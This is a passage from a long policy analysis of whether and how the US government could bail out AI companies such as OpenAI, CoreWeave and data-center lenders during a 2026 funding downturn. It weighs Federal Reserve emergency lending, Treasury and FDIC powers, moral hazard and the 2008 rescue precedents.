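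Estimates of lost investment are rougher. Quartz cites a JP Morgan analysis from October 2025 which found that technology companies' AI spending added 1.1 percentage points to US growth. According to Open Markets Institute, Sacks wrote in October or soon after that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". Singh told Axios that if OpenAI failed, "maybe as much as 50%" of the capital spending that was lifting growth would stop. He gave no model or time period for that figure, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

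Schiff puts AI investment in 2026 at nearly $1 trillion, or about 3 percent of GDP if companies spent all of it in the United States. Under Singh's guess, that investment would fall by half, removing spending worth about 1.5 percent of GDP. The loss of American output would be smaller, because companies import many of their chips and build some data centers abroad.

Together, falls in household spending and investment on this scale could easily cause a recession, but rescuing one developer would do little to prevent most of the decline. The household losses in Gopinath's estimate come from falling share prices, and paying OpenAI's debts would not necessarily persuade investors that Nvidia is worth $5 trillion.

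### Five kinds of company

OpenAI is the obvious example of a frontier developer (a company that builds the most advanced models) with large losses. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $10 billion, almost 50 percent more than in the second, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as the shares companies give employees. The *Financial Times* put the operating loss at $13.5 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. On that figure, OpenAI's operating costs were $2.35 per dollar of revenue.

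OpenAI's growth then stalled. At the end of November, its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was still about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's expectations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year but has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate, so it is not about to fail. But its bills will rise. It has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. A July presentation to investors put its planned computing costs higher, at $856 billion, and projected that it would burn $278 billion of cash, according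 to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

Those plans depend on investors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI was struggling in November to complete a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It scores high on size and links because so many suppliers are counting on its payments. It scores much lower on substitutability because most customers could move to another developer's model, although some would have to rebuild their software. The case for saving OpenAI therefore rests mostly on protecting its suppliers, who chose to rely on a company that loses money.

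A chipmaker such as Nvidia is harder to replace, because most AI companies use its chips and many have written software for them. But a break in chip production would cause damage slowly. The chips already in data centers would keep working, whereas a payment system that stops can halt business the same day. Nvidia is also very profitable, so only an extraordinary fall in orders, probably along with claims on its guarantees, would make it insolvent. Even then, its designs and engineers would be valuable to a new owner.

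The failure of a hyperscaler could do more immediate harm than that of any other technology company. Hospitals, banks and government agencies run their systems in data centers owned by Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, and they couldn't move everything to a competitor in a week. There is an overwhelming case for keeping those data centers running, but only a weak one for protecting their owners, whose other profitable businesses can absorb AI losses. Schiff notes that the companies' free cash flow, the money left after investment, is declining, but it would have to decline for a long time before Alphabet couldn't pay its debts from search advertising.

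Heavily indebted data-center operators are much more likely to fail. CoreWeave, which borrowed to buy chips that it rents out, is the best-known example. Suppose an operator owes $8 billion on chips worth $10 billion, and the chips lose half their value. If it defaults, its lenders recover about $5 billion and lose about $3 billion. Another operator can take over the building and the tenants, so one failure doesn't justify a rescue. A dozen failures at once might be more serious, because the lenders would all be selling the same chips and pushing the price down further. The 2009 guidance describes this kind of cluster.

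The argument for government help is strongest for a lender exposed to all of these companies, especially a bank. If it fails, customers that have nothing to do with AI can lose access to credit. Depositors may also withdraw money from similar banks that are sound. Schiff cites Silicon Valley Bank, which was only the sixteenth-largest American bank when it collapsed in March 2023. Its customers had tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Regulators protected all its depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit, but let its shareholders and many of its bondholders lose their money.

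That example supports emergency help for depositors and loans to other banks that are solvent but short of cash, but not saving every lender. A private credit fund that can limit withdrawals is less vulnerable to a run, and its investors accepted the risk in return for higher interest. Schiff's broad promise is hardest to keep for banks, which is awkward because he warns about them too in his article.

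### Would another company take its place?

Sacks justified his promise of no bailout by saying that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models and that "if one fails, others will take its place", Quartz reported.

Recent events mostly support him on the failure of a single company. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue during 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion, with an operating loss of only $567 million. The two companies count revenue differently, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Anthropic also raised $81 billion in its November share sale (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), so it has money to serve new customers. Forlini reports that Google and Amazon released models in late November and early December that have been popular so far.

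Investors' reaction to news of OpenAI's stalled revenue partly fits this picture. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and CoreWeave's 12 percent, while Anthropic's were roughly flat. Nvidia also had troubles of its own, because Huang, who had returned as chief executive after resigning in November, had testified at a Senate hearing the day before. Still, investors seem to have thought that OpenAI's problems would hurt its suppliers more than its main competitor.

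Sacks's argument leaves out that a competitor can take OpenAI's customers without taking on its $750 billion of commitments. Even if users switched to another chatbot, a data center built for OpenAI could stand empty and its lenders could lose money.

His argument also assumes that the five companies won't all fail together. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000 if the causes are unrelated, but 1 in 10 if any shock that ruins one ruins them all. The real chance is somewhere in between. A collapse in demand or a refusal by investors to fund AI would hurt every developer, but Google, Meta and Amazon could keep their models going with money from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such businesses to draw on, though both have large reserves.

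In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, written a few weeks after Friar's remark, Anton Leicht doubts that the government could let OpenAI fail and still protect the rest of the industry from the collapse of OpenAI's deals and the loss of confidence. His argument was more convincing in late 2025, when many people equated OpenAI with the whole industry, than it is now that Anthropic is larger and publicly traded. Even if a shock hit the whole industry, some American company would probably keep offering advanced AI, so Sacks's position is stronger on the continuity of the service than on the effects on the economy.

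### The national-security argument

A government might also save a developer for reasons unrelated to lenders or shareholders. Leicht argues that America and its allies have a clear interest in keeping American companies at the frontier of AI, even at some financial risk, and that government backstops can play a part. AI matters for weapons, intelligence and cyberdefense. If American developers ran out of money while China kept funding its own, the United States could lose a lead that would be hard to regain.

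Lockheed, a major weapons maker, is a precedent. In 1971 Congress guaranteed $250 million of bank loans to the company, after the Senate approved the plan by a single vote. Leicht attributes that rescue to Lockheed's strategic value, and the 2008–2009 rescue of the carmakers to jobs and politics. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, so a supporter of a bailout would have to argue from its strategic value.

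Open Markets Institute denies that the AI industry is strategically important. The Trump administration evidently disagrees, given its dispute with Anthropic over access to that company's models. Leicht objects that an AI crash would itself make people doubt the technology's value, since a vital industry should have met its revenue forecasts. But a technology can be vital to defense even if it loses money, just as a nuclear submarine is valuable despite earning no revenue.

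The country needs the technology and the people who understand it, and both can remain even if the company's shareholders lose their investment. A model is a set of files that a bankruptcy court can sell. Another developer can use the data centers and chips, and Leicht expects that most of the computing capacity and talent would be used elsewhere in the economy, though at much lower prices. He contrasts this with car factories, which are expensive to convert to anything else. The government can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national-security grounds.

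This answer is least certain about staff, because researchers can resign. A team that took years to assemble could break up in weeks, with some members moving abroad. An interrupted training run or a few months of confusion might matter in a close race with China. These risks could justify quick public money to pay salaries and computing bills while a court finds a buyer. If every private buyer were also in trouble, the government could buy the models and computing capacity. Either way, it could keep the work going without paying the company's existing shareholders.

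## How the government could rescue AI companies under existing law

A president could begin to rescue an AI company without first asking Congress. Existing laws let officials lend money, guarantee debts and buy shares, although Congress wrote none of them with AI companies in mind. In the 2008 crisis, the money Congress approved for rescues never made up more than a fifth of the government's support for the financial system, which peaked at $2.4 trillion, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Emergency Guarantee Authority* (2019).

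In the table, "no" in the last column means that officials could act under current law with money they already have.

| Power | Who decides | Who can get help | New vote of Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3) loans | Federal Reserve governors and the Treasury secretary | Solvent borrowers in a programme open to at least five | No |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Treasury secretary, with the president's approval | The law doesn't specify | No |
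| FDIC debt guarantees | FDIC, Federal Reserve, Treasury secretary and president | Solvent banks and their parent companies | Yes |
| Systemic-risk exception | Treasury secretary, after votes by the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards | Depositors and other creditors of a failed bank | No |
| Defense Production Act | President | Companies that national defense depends on | No |
| Federal energy loans | Energy secretary | Energy projects likely to repay | No |
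| New rescue law | Congress and the president | Anyone Congress chooses | Yes |

### Emergency loans from the Federal Reserve

Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932 to let the Fed lend to almost any person or company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed made only 123 such loans to nonfinancial companies in the 1930s, worth $1.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's March 2020 report *Federal Reserve*. It didn't lend to companies other than banks under section 13(3) again until 2008, when it rescued the insurer AIG, among others.

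Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ended rescue loans to individual companies. Under the current statute, published on the Federal Reserve's website, the Fed can lend only through a programme "with broad-based eligibility" that supplies cash to the financial system. A programme meant to keep one particular company out of bankruptcy doesn't qualify as broad-based. At least five of the seven governors must vote for the programme, although as few as two can approve a loan if the others are unavailable, according to the Federal Reserve's web summary *Emergency Credit*. The Treasury secretary must also approve the programme in advance. Borrowers must be solvent and have enough collateral to protect taxpayers, and the Fed must have evidence that they can't get adequate credit from other banks.

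The Fed added further conditions in 2015, which are listed in its *Availability and terms of credit* (2022). At least five borrowers must be eligible, the interest rate must be above the normal market rate, and new lending must stop after a year unless the governors and the Treasury secretary renew the programme. Some commenters on the draft rule worried that the Fed could put two failing companies into one programme and call it broad-based. The Federal Reserve (2015) responded by ruling out programmes meant to save "one or more" specific companies. A programme designed to keep OpenAI, CoreWeave and three other struggling companies out of bankruptcy would therefore be illegal, even though five companies could use it.

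Another commenter wanted the Fed to seek a joint resolution of Congress for each programme. The Fed declined because Congress had required something similar for some emergency actions by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), but not for these loans. The Fed only has to tell the banking committees within seven days who is borrowing, how much and on what terms, and update them every 30 days.

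The Treasury secretary's approval is therefore the main political check. In October, Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). That view gives him little reason to prepare a rescue now, but he could change his mind quickly in a panic.

Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former Fed governor, doubts that the legal limits would hold. In *Comments from the Editors*, she warns that Trump would control a bailout apparatus with "essentially limitless authority" and would probably bypass Congress (Raskin 2026). Her warning overstates his legal authority, because the law requires the governors' votes and rules out a loan designed to save one company. But the 2008 crisis gives her some support. The statute then allowed the Fed only to lend, so it set up companies and lent them the money to buy troubled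 assets. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the limits were looser than they had appeared. Courts might do little to enforce them, because taxpayers generally can't sue over government spending and a borrower has no reason to challenge its own rescue.

### When the Fed considers a company insolvent

For Fed loans, the House resolution's opposition to rescuing "insolvent" AI firms largely repeats existing law. In a letter, the Federal Reserve (2015) wrote that Dodd-Frank had ended its authority to aid a failing firm or keep one out of bankruptcy. But the statute counts a borrower as insolvent only if it is already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding.

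The Fed's rule also excludes companies that have generally not paid their undisputed debts during the previous 90 days, and it lets the Fed find a company insolvent on other grounds. The Fed can accept as evidence of solvency a signed statement in which an executive certifies that the company isn't in an insolvency proceeding and has generally paid its debts for 90 days. The executive doesn't have to certify that the company's assets exceed its debts.

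A data-center company with $70 billion of assets and $80 billion of debt could therefore truthfully sign the statement if it had kept paying its bills. The Fed could examine its accounts and refuse to lend, but the rule wouldn't require it to. The House would oppose this loan if "insolvent" has its everyday meaning, so the resolution adds a little to the law.

The word "undisputed" is also open to interpretation. According to Raskin, Oracle invoked force majeure in September to delay paying debt on a data center. A force majeure clause excuses a party from performing a contract when events beyond its control prevent it from doing so. A company that disputed its bills by invoking such a clause could leave them unpaid and still pass the 90-day test.

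A company that is merely illiquid is a harder case for the resolutions. Suppose investors withdraw from a funding round, leaving OpenAI with a month of cash, although its assets exceed its debts. The Fed couldn't create a programme for OpenAI alone. Under a different section of the act, it could lend to a single company for up to 90 days against US government bonds, but a company that owned such bonds could usually sell them instead.

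A programme for many companies might be lawful. It would have to support some part of the financial system, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the borrowers don't have to be financial firms. In 2020 the Fed bought loans that banks had made to thousands of ordinary businesses. Manríquez observes that those programmes showed how far the Fed's lending power extends. If OpenAI qualified for such a programme, it would not be insolvent, so the House text would not clearly oppose the loan.

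A sound bank can pledge its data-center loans to the Fed and borrow overnight, or sometimes for a few weeks, through the Fed's ordinary lending. This borrowing doesn't require an emergency, a vote of the Fed's governors or the Treasury secretary's approval.

### The Exchange Stabilization Fund

Congress created the Exchange Stabilization Fund in the Gold Reserve Act of 1934 to support the dollar. With the president's approval, the Treasury secretary can use it to deal in gold, foreign currencies and "other instruments of credit and securities". No other official may review the secretary's decision. The law connects the fund to stable exchange rates but doesn't list who can benefit from it.

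Treasury secretaries have interpreted that purpose broadly. During the 2008 crisis, the Treasury used the fund to stop a run on money market funds, which are American investment funds, not a currency, as The New Republic recounts. The fund provided $20 billion in a 2025 operation that critics considered political, according to an August letter to Bessent from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In the summer of 2026, the Treasury used the fund to sell euros and buy yen after the Japanese currency fell to a 40-year low. The committee complained in its letter that the Treasury had not disclosed how much it spent.

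A Treasury secretary could argue that an AI crash would drive foreign investors out of American assets and weaken the dollar, and that buying AI companies' bonds would prevent this. That would stretch the law far, but it isn't clear who could stop the purchases. The law doesn't ban helping insolvent companies, so the House resolution's opposition to such rescues matters more here than for Fed loans.

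The fund's size is a firmer limit. It held somewhat more than $200 billion in 2025, but most of that was in special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund issues to governments. The Treasury can't simply spend these on bonds. The remaining tens of billions could keep one developer going for a while but couldn't support the whole industry.

### What the FDIC can do

AI companies can't get an FDIC debt guarantee. Under Dodd-Frank, the FDIC can guarantee the debts of solvent banks and their parent companies if it and the Fed agree that there is a liquidity crisis and Congress then passes a joint resolution approving the programme. A bank with large losses on data centers might use such a guarantee to keep borrowing, but a private credit fund generally couldn't.

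The systemic-risk exception doesn't require a vote of Congress. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the solution that costs its insurance fund the least, which often means that customers with more than $250,000 in an account lose some of the excess. To prevent serious damage to the economy, the Treasury secretary can waive this rule after consulting the president, if two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Fed's board recommend it. Other banks then cover the extra cost through a special fee.

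Regulators used this exception for Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The Open Markets Institute calls the result a covert $20 billion bailout of technology entrepreneurs and venture capitalists who had millions in uninsured deposits there. Regulators could do the same if a bank with many AI startups as customers failed. The startups would recover their deposits, but taxpayers and banks would not cover the startups' business losses.

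The House text names the FDIC but probably doesn't oppose this kind of help. It opposes assistance that keeps a financial firm in business or prevents its orderly resolution, but the exception applies only after regulators have closed the bank.

### Defense, energy and company shares

The Defense Production Act of 1950 may be the most useful law for rescuing a single technology company. It lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees and purchase contracts to industries that national defense depends on. The president can't use the act's loan guarantees mainly to prevent a bankruptcy unless he certifies to Congress that the bankruptcy would directly and substantially harm defense production. The certification doesn't need Congress's approval. An AI developer seeking a rescue would most likely argue that it is vital to the military, and a president who agreed could make the certification.

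Funding is the bigger obstacle. Officials can spend only what Congress has already provided for the act, which is far too little to pay OpenAI's computing bills. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

The Energy Department can lend much more, but it lends to energy projects, such as power plants and transmission lines, and the law requires a reasonable prospect of repayment. These loans could help a utility whose data-center customers were in trouble, but they couldn't pay for an AI developer's chips or salaries. The department can also renegotiate existing loans. In 2025 it postponed some of the payments that the mining company Lithium Americas owed and received the right to 5 percent of the company's shares.

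The government's purchase of Intel shares in August 2025 shows how officials can buy part of a company without a new vote in Congress. The administration paid about $8.9 billion for a tenth of Intel, using grants that Congress had approved as aid to chipmaking and that Intel was already due to receive. Most of the money came from the CHIPS Act of 2022, a law to subsidize American chip factories, and the rest from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

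The same method would be difficult to use for OpenAI, which has no comparable amount of unpaid federal grants. Officials would need to find money with a legal purpose broad enough to cover buying shares in an AI developer. The method would be much easier to use for a chipmaker or a defense contractor.

### New money from Congress

Only Congress could fund a rescue on the scale of the $700 billion it approved in October 2008. The 2008 law let the Treasury buy troubled assets and shares, and the Treasury also used it to lend to carmakers. A similar law today could cover anyone Congress wanted to help, including a single company or insolvent companies.

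Schiff's clause, as Political Wire quotes it, directly addresses only this kind of rescue, though his later appeal to regulators suggests that he would also object to the others.

Congress also indirectly influences emergency lending, because the Fed prefers not to risk large losses itself. In March 2020 the Treasury initially pledged $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to absorb losses on the Fed's programmes. Congress then added up to $454 billion. The Fed planned to buy about $10 of corporate bonds with good credit ratings for every dollar of protection. If the stabilization fund could spare $20 billion, that ratio would support purchases of $200 billion, less than a third of the debt that companies issued for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026. A larger programme would probably require Congress to provide money or the Fed to take more risk.

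Lawmakers can help the industry without spending money. Raskin and Kristina Karlsson call the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act a "regulatory AI bailout" because it would remove environmental reviews for data centers and other projects. Congress was considering the bill in November. The bill would also require data-center companies to pay for the energy they take from the grid. Faster permits could increase the industry's profits but wouldn't cover anyone's losses, so the bill is not a bailout in the usual sense.

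### Could the Fed buy data-center bonds?

The most likely rescue would probably help investors before it helped AI companies. Suppose investors panic about AI debt and sell data-center bonds at steep discounts, including bonds that depend on rent from healthy companies such as Meta. The Fed's ordinary powers don't let it buy corporate bonds, but it could set up a special-purpose vehicle, lend it $90 billion and ask the Treasury to contribute $10 billion to absorb the first losses. The vehicle would offer to buy highly rated data-center bonds from any American bank, insurer or investment fund that met its conditions.

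The Fed did much the same for corporate bonds in 2020. It bought them at market value and only if they were due within five years, a limit that would exclude Meta's Louisiana bonds. But the Fed set that limit itself and could set a longer one.

This would probably be lawful if officials designed it carefully. The vehicle would be a new and solvent borrower, and if the sellers counted as participants, far more than five would be eligible. The Fed would have to identify a market that needed cash. The market for data-center bonds is small compared with the whole corporate bond market, but the rule sets no minimum size. In its explanation of the rule, the Fed also approves of a 2008 programme that supported bonds backed by specific kinds of debt, such as car loans and student loans.

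The programme would be most open to challenge over its purpose. If most of the eligible bonds depended on rent from OpenAI, opponents could argue that the Fed had designed the programme to keep OpenAI out of bankruptcy. Meeting the five-participant minimum would not rule out that argument, because a thousand insurers and funds could all be selling bonds that depended on the same tenant.

The Treasury's $10 billion could also cause a legal problem. In December 2020 Congress closed the corporate bond programme and barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for another programme that was "the same". Officials would presumably argue that a programme that bought only data-center bonds was different.

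The purchases would help investors who already own the bonds. Suppose an insurer owns bonds with a face value of $1 billion that would sell for $800 million in the panic. The Fed's announcement raises the market price to $900 million, and the insurer sells to the vehicle at that price, leaving it $100 million better off. If the bonds are later repaid in full, the vehicle gains $100 million plus interest. If the tenant fails and the vehicle recovers only $600 million, it loses $300 million.

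At 90 cents on the dollar, the vehicle's $100 billion would buy bonds with a face value of about $111 billion. If those bonds turned out to be worth less than 81 cents on the dollar, the Treasury would lose its entire contribution, and the Fed would bear any further losses.

In these sales, the vehicle would pay the investors who held the bonds, not the data center's owner. The owner would benefit the next time it borrowed. If the programme lowered interest rates on new data-center bonds from 10 to 7 percent, the owner would save $30 million a year in interest on each new $1 billion of debt. Higher bond prices would also benefit investors who kept their bonds and the large banks that lend to those investors.

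Much of this help might arrive before the Fed bought any bonds. In 2020 companies could borrow again soon after the Fed announced its corporate bond programmes. The Fed eventually bought only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds, although it had been prepared to buy up to $750 billion.

The House resolution does not clearly oppose this programme. Casar names section 13(3) in the draft, but mainly to oppose using it to rescue insolvent AI firms and exposed financial firms. A healthy insurer that sold some bonds would not be insolvent or need rescue, and the Fed would describe its purpose as restoring a market. The resolution would more clearly oppose the programme if it were keeping a failing lender in business. So the sponsors could adopt their resolution in full and still have no agreed position on the type of rescue the Fed is best equipped to carry out.

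### Limits that would bind

To set a binding limit, Congress would have to pass a law. It could amend section 13(3) or restrict what agencies spend. The Congressional Research Service lists possible changes to emergency lending, including tighter rules on who can borrow, what collateral the Fed accepts and how much one borrower can receive.

Congress could address the gaps in the data-center example with two changes. It could define a company as insolvent if its debts exceeded a fair valuation of its assets, even if it was still paying its bills. It could also limit the share of a programme that could depend on one company. Under a 5 percent limit, no more than $5 billion of a $100 billion programme could go to bonds that relied on OpenAI's rent, no matter how many investors owned them.

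Congress could also restrict rescues through its annual spending bills, which often prohibit an agency from using money for a particular purpose. A clause in one of these bills could stop the Treasury, the Energy Department or the Pentagon from buying shares in AI developers or guaranteeing their debts. Trump would find it harder to veto than a separate bill, because he would also be rejecting the money that keeps the government running. But the clause would normally last only a year, and it wouldn't apply to the Fed, which funds itself from its own income.

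A ban on share purchases could also appeal to some conservatives. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, an article in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, Kyrylenko (2026) objects that government stakes in AI would concentrate even more power in Washington.

Congress has tried to narrow emergency lending before. The Republican-controlled House passed bills to further limit section 13(3) in 2015 (H.R. 3189) and 2017 (H.R. 10), but neither became law. A 2015 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, would have required at least five eligible borrowers and an interest rate at least five percentage points above the government's own. The Fed then put the five-borrower minimum in its rule. Warren is now in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee. Schiff or Waters could use these bills as models, but they would still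 have to decide how to treat AI because the bills concerned emergency lending in general.

Congress can also undo such limits. The 2008 rescue act barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again. During the market panic of March 2020, Congress suspended that ban for the rest of the year. Congress could likewise lift a ban on AI rescues, although it would at least have to vote to do so.

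### The case against tying the Fed's hands

Fed officials have long argued that tighter limits would make a panic worse. When Janet Yellen chaired the Fed, she warned that H.R. 3189 would leave it almost powerless in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Her successor, Jerome Powell, argued while he was a governor that the Fed needs to be able to respond quickly because nobody can predict where the next threat will emerge.

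Speed matters most when sound companies can't borrow because lenders can't tell which companies are sound. Requiring Congress to approve each programme could leave these companies waiting for weeks. In September 2008, the House initially rejected the rescue act, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent that day. The Fed's loans also turned out well for taxpayers. According to the Congressional Research Service, borrowers repaid all the emergency credit from that crisis with interest, and the Fed earned more than $30 billion.

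That profit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Fed took risks that could have ended badly, and its own support helped borrowers recover. Jeb Hensarling, a Republican who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, argued that emergency lending encourages companies to take too much risk. Ben Bernanke, who led the Fed during the crisis, compared abolishing it for that reason to closing the fire department to encourage fire safety. He thought it was better to tighten regulation, which he likened to a stricter fire code. But the Fed has no general power to supervise AI developers or private credit funds, so they can come to rely on its emergency loans without following the rules that banks do.

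In *Guarantor of Last Resort*, Columbia law professor Kathryn Judge proposes expanding the government's emergency powers with a standing authority to guarantee debts during a panic. The guarantees would give officials time to find out what had gone wrong and decide who should bear the losses. But officials might guarantee the debts of insolvent companies along with those of sound ones, and creditors could use the extra time to get their money out.

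A complete ban on emergency support for AI debt would be particularly risky now that the industry borrows so much. If a crisis unrelated to AI, such as a war or a pandemic, froze the bond market, the Fed would have to leave nearly a third of the highly rated debt that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026 out of any general programme. A limit on how much support could depend on any one company would avoid most of this problem. The Fed could still include AI bonds in a general programme, but it would be much harder to use the programme to save OpenAI.

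## Whether a promise of no bailouts would be believed

Schiff's resolution could make the AI industry safer only if lenders and shareholders believed it and took fewer risks as a result. Governments have made similar promises, and some lasted only a few days.

### How the hope of a rescue changes a bet

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Consider a data-center project with an equal chance of gaining $100 million and losing $120 million. It loses $10 million on average, so investors who had to bear the full loss would turn it down. If the government covered half of any loss, investors could lose only $60 million and would gain $20 million on average. Taxpayers would lose $30 million on average, so the country as a whole would still lose $10 million.

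Investors can only guess whether the government will step in. Their average result depends on that guess.

| Chance of a rescue, in investors' view | Average result for investors ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 |
| 20% | −4 |
| One third | 0 |
| 50% | +5 |
| 80% | +14 |
| 100% | +20 |

A promise would stop this project only if it lowered their estimate below the break-even point of one third. A drop from 40 to 30 percent would be enough, but a drop from 80 to 50 percent would not, even though they partly believed the promise.

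Worse projects are easier to stop. If the project could lose $150 million, investors would go ahead only if they saw at least a two-thirds chance of a rescue, so lowering that perceived chance from 80 to 50 percent would deter them. A promise that investors only partly believe can therefore still prevent the most wasteful projects.

This reasoning assumes that investors know the odds. The Congressional Progressive Caucus accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of making increasingly reckless bets on AI, but people also make reckless bets because they are too optimistic. If investors wrongly believed this project had a 70 percent chance of success, they would expect to gain $34 million without any help, and a promise of no bailouts would not deter them. Many people in the industry expect enormous profits from AI, so moral hazard may explain only part of the borrowing.

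### Why governments break the promise

Suppose the government promises not to help, but investors build the project anyway and it loses $120 million. Its collapse would cost suppliers, workers and other companies a further $80 million. A rescue would prevent that damage and cost taxpayers $60 million. A government that cares about both taxpayers and bystanders would therefore break its promise, because the rescue would save them $20 million on balance. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out. Investors who foresee this will ignore the promise.

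Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a competent and well-meaning government can have trouble making a promise that people believe. Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once people live there, however, dams and levees are worth their cost. People know this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams.

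Kydland and Prescott also worked through a general case with two periods. A government's policy in the second period affects public welfare directly, but it also affects what people do in the first period, because they try to predict it. By the second period people have already made those decisions, so a government that then chooses the best available policy considers only the direct effect. The country ends up worse off than if the government had been unable to choose.

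Kydland and Prescott's argument makes two strong assumptions. The first is that everyone agrees on what the government should aim for. The second is that people form rational expectations, meaning that they make no systematic mistakes in predicting policy. The problem arises even when everyone agrees, and disagreement or incompetence would only add to it. The argument also holds if people can predict policy only partly. Lenders don't have to know what a Treasury secretary will do, as long as they know that a rescue becomes more likely as the damage grows.

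Kydland and Prescott proposed replacing case-by-case decisions with rules, preferably simple ones, so that everyone would notice a breach. They suggested that Congress could write rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years, which would leave little room for changes of mind. But they also allowed for quicker changes in emergencies, and nearly every bailout happens in an emergency. In their example of a flood plain, the rule was a ban on building there. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on how much companies could borrow, which is very different from a promise not to help them afterwards. Their work helped earn them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*.

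If an AI company's competitors take the same risks it does, they could all get into trouble at once. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) studies banks that can either keep cash for a bad year or invest it and rely on short-term loans. In a crisis, the central bank can help by lowering borrowing costs, but this helps every borrower at once and does some harm to the rest of the economy. Much of that harm is the same no matter how many banks are in trouble.

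Suppose, with made-up numbers, that stepping in does $100 million of harm however many banks are helped, and that each bank saved is worth $20 million to the public. The central bank would refuse to help four banks, worth $80 million, but would help six, worth $120 million. A bank would therefore be foolish to take a risk alone, but can expect help if it takes the same risk as all its competitors. Farhi and Tirole found that banks in their model would choose to fail at the same time. Breaking them into smaller banks would not solve the problem, but limiting their short-term debt would, because they could then survive a crisis without help and the central bank would have no reason to step in.

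AI companies resemble these banks in that developers, chipmakers, data-center operators and their lenders are all betting on the same growth in demand. The government might well let one of them fail but rescue the group if they were all in trouble at once. The comparison is weaker on debt, since the bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus don't fall due for decades. Farhi and Tirole also assume that the banks' managers are indispensable, whereas a new owner could run a bankrupt data center.

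One part of their model offers some support for Schiff's position. In it, banks are unsure whether the central banker is tough or inclined to give in. A rescue would reveal an inclination to give in and encourage banks to take more risk later, so even a central banker who wanted to help might refuse, to protect a reputation for toughness. But this holds only if the banks already think the central banker is fairly likely to be tough and the troubled loans are small enough. If the losses are large, the central banker pays for a rescue and loses that reputation.

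### The refusal that lasted a day

During the 2008 crisis, the government refused one bailout and then granted another within days. In March the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, so lenders had reason to expect more rescues. In September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson declined to put public money into Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September with more than $600 billion of debt. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took almost 80 percent of the company.

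Officials later argued that they had no legal way to save Lehman because it lacked enough sound collateral, though some economists dispute this. Either way, lenders who had counted on a rescue lost heavily, and the panic that followed made the government much more willing to help the next company.

Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, argues that creditors had lent to the big firms at very low rates because they expected the government to prevent a failure, given how much damage one would do to everyone else. He thinks they were right about the damage. When Lehman failed, there was no safe procedure for closing a firm like it. A government that wants to keep a promise of no bailouts therefore needs to prepare for a failure as well as announce that it will allow one.

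Congress changed its mind almost as quickly. On 29 September, five weeks before an election for every House seat, the House rejected the $700 billion rescue bill by 228 votes to 205. The Senate passed a revised version on 1 October, adding tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance. The House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171. The bill had gained 58 "yes" votes in four days, mostly from members who had just opposed it in public.

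A later Senate vote delayed the rescue of the carmakers only briefly. On 11 December a bill to lend them money fell short of the 60 votes it needed to proceed. Eight days later President George W. Bush announced $17.4 billion in loans to General Motors and Chrysler from the money Congress had approved in October.

### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, whose stated purposes include "to protect the American taxpayer by ending bailouts". Unlike Schiff's resolution, the act created new powers to close large financial firms and new rules for banks. When President Obama signed it, he said there would be no more tax-funded bailouts.

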